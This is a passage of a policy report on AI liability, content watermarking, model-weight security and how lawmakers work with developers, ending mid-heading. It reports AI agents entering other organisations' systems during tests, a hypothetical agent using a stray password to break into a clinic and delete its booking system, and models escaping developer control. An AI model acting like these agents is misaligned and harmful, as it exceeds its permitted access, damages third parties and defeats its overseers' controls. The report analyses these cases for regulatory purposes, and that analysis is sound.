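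Present tests can support the letter's standard for narrow claims about weak models. If a model can't complete the easiest steps of designing a weapon, even with expert help and plenty of time, an examiner can reasonably rule out the harder ones. Tests can't support the standard for a model that has the dangerous ability and relies on filters or training to block its use. In that case, an examiner can say at most that a skilled team tried for a certain time and failed to get past the safeguards. An authority that applied the letter literally would have to refuse nearly every frontier model.

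It could do so openly, as a ban, or choose a lower standard and publish it. A useful certificate would state which dangers the examiners tested for, how many hours they spent, what access they had and how likely a failure could still be. It would also need an expiry date, because somebody may find a way past the safeguards the following week.

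## Liability, content marking and leaked models

Some models will cause harm even after passing every test. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed three ways to establish who is responsible. Liability law would hold companies responsible for injuries their systems cause. Marks in content would identify the machine that made a fake picture or article, and marks in a model would identify the person who leaked a copy.

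Victims don't always know whose AI agent was responsible, or even that an intrusion took place. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages made RubyGems, a registry of shared software, pause new signups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during tests that year had not detected the activity themselves.

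Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the standards institute NIST find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This would help with agents that companies run openly, but an agent that has escaped its developer's controls is less likely to show its registration.

### One accident, two companies

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages office computers. A payroll company deploys it, gives it administrator passwords and switches off the setting that requires human approval before it acts. When the agent can't finish a task, it uses a password from an old file to enter a clinic's network, where it deletes the booking system. The clinic loses $10 million.

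To prove negligence, the clinic has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) lists these as the usual elements. Test records might show that the developer knew its agent used stray passwords and sold it anyway, but the developer holds those records, and the clinic may have to sue before it can see them.

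Under strict liability, the clinic only has to show that the agent caused the loss or, in most product liability law, that a defect in the agent caused it. It doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Joint and several liability covers a separate issue, how much each company owes. The victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. If a court puts 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the payroll company, but the developer has only $2 million left and can't cover its share, the victim can collect the rest from the payroll company.

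| Rule | Developer pays | Payroll company pays | Clinic's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each company pays its own share | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Negligence, joint and several | $2 million | $8 million | None |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | $2 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| Strict liability for the developer, joint and several with the payroll company | $2 million | $8 million | None |

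Joint and several liability protects the clinic at the payroll company's expense. The payroll company can ask the developer for the $5 million it paid beyond its share, but the developer has nothing left. A company that could face the same bill has good reason to check a developer's finances and safety record before buying.

FLI recommended something close to the last row. At a minimum, developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to perform critical functions would be strictly liable for harm. They would also be jointly and severally liable with any deployers they had authorised, even implicitly, to use the system. FLI did not say whether a deployer that took every sensible precaution would owe as much as a careless one. It also wanted liability for harm to "society", but did not say who could sue or how a court would measure the harm.

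The case for strict liability is that developers know far more about their systems than the people those systems hurt, and can do more to make them safe. Critics object to the cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that an American liability bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, and that this would weaken the United States in the AI race. That cost is real, but without liability the clinic would have to pay the $10 million itself.

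### What European law covers

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each member state's law.

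The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence it has been ordered to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

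The clinic would still get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim compensation. A patient injured by the deletion could sue, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The payroll company would probably not be liable, since the directive covers businesses that make or substantially modify a product, not those that only use it.

Manufacturers also keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often say that their models' new abilities surprised them.

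### The American bills of 2026

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, fits human intruders better than software. Dickinson Wright notes that a victim can sue over losses of at least $5,000, but that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Nobody at the payroll company meant to enter the clinic's network. One clause covers reckless damage, and Mondaq suggests that it could apply to a company that deliberately disables an agent's safeguards while leaving the agent connected to outside networks. Even under that clause, the access must be intentional, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts when an agent chose the target.

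Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. The recklessness is presumably the operator's, since an agent has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley likewise said in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable if they deployed agents recklessly.

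The bill is milder than FLI's plan in that a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. It is harsher in that, according to Murphy, the heads of large AI companies could go to prison. "Had reason to know" is a low standard for a prison sentence. At the October panel that Keith covered, speakers warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent had broken the law. Congress could keep the "reason to know" standard for civil claims and require actual knowledge for criminal charges.

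Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties such as the clinic to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring still listed both proposals as business for the new Congress.

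The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, is closer to FLI's recommendation. It would treat AI systems as products. Developers could be liable for defective design, failure to warn or breach of warranty, or under strict liability, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains. Deployers could be liable for misusing a system or for substantially modifying it without permission. A deployer that was not independently liable could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The payroll company could not rely on this, because its developer is nearly bankrupt.

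American courts have started to treat AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. But many AI systems change after release, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data. A court then has to decide which version was defective, and the developer may no longer have a copy of it.

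Contracts can also shift the cost. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The clinic never signed those terms, so they should not block its claim, but they could stop the payroll company from recovering anything from the developer. The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability.

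### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is developing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $50 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure reduces the expected harm by

0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

and is well worth buying. But the most the company can lose is its own $10 billion, so the measure reduces the company's expected loss by only

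0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution. Strict liability doesn't help, because it makes claims easier to prove but the company would still be too small to pay the damages. A company worth $1 trillion would have a much stronger incentive to take the precaution, although its value would collapse after a disaster and the victims would receive far less than $1 trillion.

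Compulsory insurance could help by setting money aside before an accident and by giving insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge more for weak safeguards. The panel in Keith discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each large reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the owners contribute. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to cover any costs above that.

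The nuclear pool is large because it draws on more than 90 reactors. If six AI developers each promised $1 billion, their pool would cover 0.6% of the trillion-dollar disaster, though the developers would have a reason to watch one another. An insurer cares only about the part of the loss it has agreed to cover, and it has no history of AI disasters to price from. Insurance would be most useful for accidents the size of the clinic's, or a few hundred times larger.

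A regulator can penalize a company before anyone is hurt. In the example, the safety measure costs the company $45 million more than it saves, so a fine above $45 million for skipping it would make it worth buying if the regulator caught every violation. If the regulator caught only half, the fine would have to exceed $90 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one. Both methods require somebody to judge how large the risk was, so a country that relied on liability would still need the testing that a regulator provides.

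### Marks in text and signatures on pictures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would fit. A statistical watermark influences the choice among them. Researchers at the University of Maryland published one such method in January 2023. It uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers should notice nothing, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

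If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. When the detector counts g of them, it calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

When 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in 100 million tries. If someone has a different model rephrase the passage and only 110 green tokens remain, z falls to 1.4, and about one ordinary text in 11 would score as high. No teacher or editor should accuse anyone on that evidence. Short texts are hard to judge even without rephrasing, since 14 or more green tokens out of 20 will turn up by chance about once in 17 tries.

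Translation and heavy editing weaken the mark. It is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or some computer code. Someone running an open model on their own machine can usually delete the code that adds the mark. Detecting the mark identifies the model that wrote the text, but not the person who asked for it.

Pictures, sound and video can also carry a signed provenance record. Under C2PA, a standard developed by a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, a camera or image generator calculates a hash of the file, adds details of how the file was made and signs the result with a private key. Viewing software checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. The two will differ if the file has changed since it was signed, unless the editing program added its own signed entry with the new hash.

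Such a record is very hard to forge but very easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload. Most genuine pictures have never had one, so a missing record doesn't show whether a picture is real. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is real either, because somebody could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen. Developers can combine the two methods by hiding a watermark in the picture that points to a stored copy of the record.

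FLI asked for standards that would let "a reasonable person" tell whether content was synthetic and whether anyone had changed it. Current methods can do this when the content's makers cooperate. FLI also sensibly wanted to protect creators' privacy, since a photographer in a dictatorship may need to prove that a picture is unaltered without revealing who took it.

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators of text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The marks must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", a standard that is realistic but open to dispute. Since August, businesses that publish deepfakes have also had to disclose that the content is AI-generated. They must do the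 same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

Some American proposals are much narrower. The REAL Act, which Steptoe (2026) lists among the bills before Congress, would require disclosure when federal officials use content that AI has created or manipulated. It would not apply to anyone else, but officials are easier to supervise than everyone who posts online.

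### What a mark could have done about LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights (the parameters) publicly online. FLI called this the first time a major technology company's restricted language model had been released to the public. In April, it noted that Meta still hadn't determined who was responsible.

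FLI wanted governments to make developers watermark their models, and described two methods. In one, the developer makes small changes to chosen parameters so that together they form a code. Reading the code requires a copy of the weights. In the other, the developer trains the model to give particular answers to a few questions that nobody else is likely to ask. The owner can then test a suspected copy through a chat window, even if the thief keeps the weights hidden.

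To find a leaker, Meta would have had to give each researcher a copy with a different mark and then match the leaked copy to its list. That might have discouraged a careless researcher. But if a hacker had taken the file from a researcher's computer, Meta could have used the mark to trace it only to the victim of the theft. Two researchers could also have compared their copies and blurred the marks, and further training can weaken them.

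Watermarks help courts punish people who leak models, and they deter people who expect to be caught. But even a perfect watermark would not have undone the LLaMA leak, because a court can't remove every copy of a file once thousands of people have it. FLI's claim that watermarks give "effective protection against stealing" was therefore too strong.

The leak led to no known catastrophe, and in July 2023 Meta let the public download Llama 2, the leaked model's successor. A leak would be far more serious if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

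### Guarding the weights

Later proposals focused more on preventing the theft. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Laws have been less specific. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers choose their own protections. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would require frontier developers to "maintain a robust security programme", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Another 2026 bill would make companies disclose unauthorised access to weights, PYMNTS reported.

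One useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days, which gives the developer time to notice. This limit can be practical because answers to customers are short, although a busy service would need a higher one. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so developers also have to restrict who can enter the building and copy the files.

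Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for NIST to help American companies resist foreign distillation campaigns. Text watermarks may also help, because researchers have found that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up detectable traces of the watermark. Those traces would support a complaint against the copier but, as with LLaMA, the copy would still exist.

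### Where a pause would help

Legislators can write liability and content rules without a pause, as the EU did while developers trained several generations of models. They would need the same rules during a pause, because products already on sale would go on causing accidents and producing fakes. A liability law can also cover harm that predates it, as the AI LEAD Act would in suits filed after it passed, although Mondaq warns that this raises questions of fairness. A marking rule can cover only pictures made after it takes effect.

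Watermarking a model doesn't require a pause either. Security is a stronger reason for one, because a developer that improves its defences after a theft can't get the stolen model back. A company that can't protect its current models from a capable thief should not train a more dangerous one until it can. A regulator could impose that condition on one developer at a time. A general pause would make more sense if inspectors found that hardly any developers could meet it.

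Security would also matter more during a pause. The best existing models would remain the most capable for longer, so stealing one would be more valuable, especially to a country that had not joined the pause.

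## How lawmakers would work with developers

Lawmakers need facts that only developers have, such as what a company plans to train next, which tests its models failed, and what went wrong afterwards. After reviewing more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to CFO Dive. Officials could not have done that review themselves because Anthropic held the records.

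Companies don't always share what they know. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, gave senators the example of Babcock & Wilcox, whose engineers had identified the design problem behind the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident before it happened, but the company had not told its customers. A developer also has a stake in how lawmakers use its information, since the same test result could justify a short reporting form or a ban on its main product.

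The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2023 letter that developers "must work with policymakers", but did not explain how. Governments and companies have since tried several methods.

| Channel | What companies gave | What bound them | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Opinions and written statements | Nothing | A policy roadmap, but no law |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promises on testing, security and watermarks | Their reputations, and perhaps consumer law | Uneven compliance |
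| EU Code of Practice, 2024–25 | Comments on drafts, then signatures | The AI Act | A detailed code that most leading Western developers signed |
| Company-drafted bills, 2026 | Legislative text | Nothing unless Congress passes it | Criticism and a promised rewrite |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | A promise of access from inside the company | Public pledges | Proposals in Congress for continuous evaluation |
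| White House Accord, 2026 | Promises on controls, audits and board oversight | No legal duty | Regular meetings to agree on standards |

### Talks behind closed doors

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, with about 150 participants in total. At the first forum, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads joined union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers in front of more than 60 senators. Reporters could not attend, nobody testified under oath, and most senators could only listen. Schumer said every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but agreeing to that committed them to very little.

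The written statements show more clearly what guests wanted. Tegmark, FLI's president, repeated its requests for a federal authority, registration of large training runs, and licences. He added that a licence should limit the publication of a model's weights where necessary, because publication can't be reversed.

In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap that proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most regulation to the Senate's committees. It did not include Tegmark's central authority or his licences. The AI Now Institute and other groups replied in a "shadow report" that the process had favoured industry. Companies may have influenced the result, but senators from both parties also had their own reasons to prefer funding to licences. Without a transcript of the meetings, outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

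Private meetings have continued. The House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing with Anthropic's Jack Clark in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that in June, Altman presented OpenAI's plan for federal rules to congressional leaders of both parties and to Bernie Sanders. Closed meetings are useful when a company needs to describe a security flaw that it could not safely discuss in public, but that doesn't justify keeping a company's requests for changes to a bill secret.

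### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House. They said they would protect unreleased model weights, develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI content, and test new models before release, partly with outside experts. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises on testing and security covered only models more powerful than those already available. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

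No statute required them to do any of this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, so breaking a public promise carries some legal risk. But vague promises are hard to enforce that way.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security they chose not to describe, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct. Still, the public could not tell careful companies from careless ones, and making that possible was part of the reason for asking for the commitments.

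President Trump used a similar method in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent board committee would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

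The accord's provisions for an auditor and a board committee go beyond the promises of 2023, but it appoints no common auditor and specifies no test method. It also creates no new legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and could easily choose ones they already satisfy.

These meetings may also raise an antitrust problem. American companies can generally lobby the government together, but an agreement among competitors to stop training or delay products could be an illegal restraint of trade. In September 2026, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A broad exemption would let companies coordinate on safety, but might let them keep out rivals. The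 Defense Production Act has a narrower exemption, which protects certain voluntary agreements among companies if federal officials sponsor them, attend the meetings and keep records. Congress could set the same conditions for talks about pausing.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU passed its AI Act before asking developers to help with the details. The Act's description of duties for general-purpose models is short, so the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice to explain how developers could comply. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, academics, rights holders and members of civil society groups.

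Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside the company. They published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each one. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act.

This process improved on the Senate's forums because independent experts controlled the text and anyone could see how it changed. Outsiders could also start using it early. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, used the third draft to publish a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, and later wrote a version based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Smaller developers could use such a sample to see what they would have to write.

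Access was still unequal. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that most other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Critics blamed industry pressure. The change may also have reflected doubts about how far the Act allowed the Code to go, and the drafts alone don't show why it was made.

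By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing was voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. A year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed Trump's accord, which suggests that an agreement requires little of companies when it isn't backed by law.

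### Bills written by companies

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately shared with congressional offices. The draft grew out of the company's June framework, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending threshold would bring in a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would miss.

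Anthropic's proposed bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

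The draft's most disputed part is the power to block a model, which would work as follows:

1. Commerce identifies a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
2. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds automated AI research that makes these risks worse.
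3. Commerce explains why a less restrictive measure would not solve the problem.
4. Commerce asks the federal district court in Washington, DC to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The company can carry on until a judge agrees.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop the model before arguing the case. The extra delay in Anthropic's version might be harmless if the danger were slow-moving, but a model that was already attacking other computers could do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepared a petition. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, also objected that the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the danger to the public. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects Calvin's comments and those of other critics.

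Anthropic had a reason to distrust officials. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and acknowledged that a president could abuse a shutdown power against a company he disliked. Having a judge decide is a good protection against that. Congress could keep this protection and reduce the delay by letting Commerce stop a model for, say, 72 hours while the court decides.

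Anthropic took the damage threshold from California law, where it helps to define the risks that companies must plan for and report. A high threshold does less harm there than in a rule that decides when the government may act. Under the draft, the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, though the testing and reporting duties would still apply. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore went too far in suggesting that the government could not regulate such a model.

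The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should not do this without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this standard and was in places weaker than existing state laws. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, instead warned that the low threshold for frontier models could hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

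On 18 October, two days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to rewrite the section on state law and reconsider the damage threshold. He also said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. thezvi reprints his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino pointed out that the draft would already require a report when a model breaks out of containment and enters another system, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement is better than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The criticism quickly improved the proposal, but it began only because somebody leaked the text to a reporter.

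The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, raised the more practical objection that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan depended on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Lawmakers would therefore have to build these methods before imposing the duties that rely on them. A company may find it easy to support a demanding audit that nobody will be able to conduct for years.

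Advocacy groups can write bills too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed that a regulator, rather than each developer, should set the safety standards. Developers that complied with the federal law would also satisfy state rules that were no stricter, but states could still demand more. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Exame reports that ARI still praised Anthropic's draft for the access it gives evaluators, so the two texts could be combined.

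### Evaluators inside the laboratory

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who works in the laboratory could see problems that an annual auditor misses, such as a team skipping a test to meet a deadline. The evaluator could also ask engineers what happened while they still remember it. Having an evaluator on site would help most during training and early internal use, when the company may have published nothing about the model.

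A pledge by two companies is only a start, since either can withdraw it. The arrangement's value also depends on who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them, what they can see, and whether they can warn a regulator without the company's permission. A contract or law would have to specify these terms, because an evaluator whom the company hires, pays and can silence would have little independence.

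In other industries, public employees do this job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants and moves them after several years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. AI regulators have fewer qualified people to send, so private evaluators may be necessary at first, but they could still report to the government.

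Congress may turn the pledges into law. AP lists continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals in December 2026. Bullock noted that auditors would work continuously under Anthropic's draft, and expected later bills on embedded auditors to be more ambitious.

### The evidence on capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or a regulator come to favor the interests of the regulated industry. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how it might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials see as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mostly that companies would get weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals.

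This is good evidence about the methods that informed people had noticed, but weak evidence about how often those methods work, because the researchers collected opinions and did not compare laws with and without industry influence.

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, but that covered every issue it lobbied Congress on. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Disclosure forms list the bills a lobbyist discussed, but not the changes the lobbyist asked for.

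Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Meta put $65 million into politics but later took back $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. These sums show how much the donors cared about the outcome, but they don't show that the donors got the results they wanted.

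Changes to a bill's text are better evidence. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of them and publicly credited the company. The amendments dropped a planned state office for frontier models, limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred, and dropped criminal penalties for false statements to the state. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended version.

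Documents released by the European Commission and reported by Time magazine show that OpenAI argued in 2022 against treating its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. The EU's final AI Act does not treat them that way, although it gives their developers other duties. Many officials had independently wanted to regulate AI by its use, so OpenAI may have been supporting what they already planned.

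Chip policy is just as hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senator Elizabeth Warren announced a bill to restrict chip exports after a private meeting with Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In both cases, officials did what the company wanted, but they may have been planning to do so anyway. Claims of company influence should meet the same standard of proof whether or not one likes the policy.

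Companies can also affect a bill without persuading anyone to change it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that negotiations had stalled. The market news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put an almost finished Senate bill on hold. Punchbowl's sources were anonymous and the bill's text was not public, so the company may have been trying to strengthen or weaken the bill.

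AI companies disagree about regulation, which helps lawmakers. Anthropic supported AI safety rules in a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI and Google opposed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If one company calls a test impossible and another already uses it, officials know which claim to investigate.

Semafor reports that members of both parties are wary of working with the industry at all. But rules written without developers may be unworkable. A developer's engineers would probably have noticed quickly that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could block safety repairs. Lawmakers should therefore ask developers what a rule would do, but keep the decision about how much risk to allow.

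### Safeguards and where governments have used them

Publishing summaries of developers' contacts with officials is an easy way to discourage improper influence. For most pending rules at the Federal Communications Commission, a company that privately discusses the rule with officials must put a summary in the public record, usually within two business days. Congress could adopt a similar practice for a pause, with secrets kept in a protected version. The summary should include any text the company asked officials to add or remove.

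Lawmakers can also publish drafts before they commit to them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Critics could respond before the sponsors introduced a bill. Researchers could also compare successive versions with companies' written requests, which would give them much better evidence of capture.

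Outside experts and affected groups need enough time and money to take part. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, a US agency can form a committee of affected parties, normally with no more than 25 members, to draft a rule in public. The agency still seeks public comments afterwards. The committee seeks unanimous agreement unless it chooses another standard. Requiring unanimity would be risky during a pause because one developer could block any agreement. Lawmakers could keep the public meetings but make the committee advisory, and pay members who don't represent companies.

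Limits on officials leaving to work for developers are harder to get right. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic has hired Elizabeth Kelly, who led the government's AI Safety Institute under Biden, and also employs policy staff who worked for Republicans. Such people understand how government works, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid upsetting it. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. The same rule could apply to AI regulators, but a much longer ban might scare away the few specialists willing to take a public salary.

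Governments with their own technical staff have less need to rely on what companies tell them. Anthropic says it already submits models to the American and British government institutes before release. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate incidents using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. Those contacts can explain an event quickly, but members will need independent staff to judge whether a company's explanation is true.

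Lying is riskier for witnesses under oath. Altman and the other witnesses swore an oath at the Senate hearing of May 2023, unlike the guests at Schumer's forums that autumn. Huang appeared before lawmakers at one private and one public hearing in December 2026, but AP reports that he did little to ease their concerns. Even an honest witness may not know what a company's models did. Anthropic found its intrusions only after a long search, so lawmakers should require executives to swear both that their answers are true and that they searched particular records.

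### How a pause changes the bargaining

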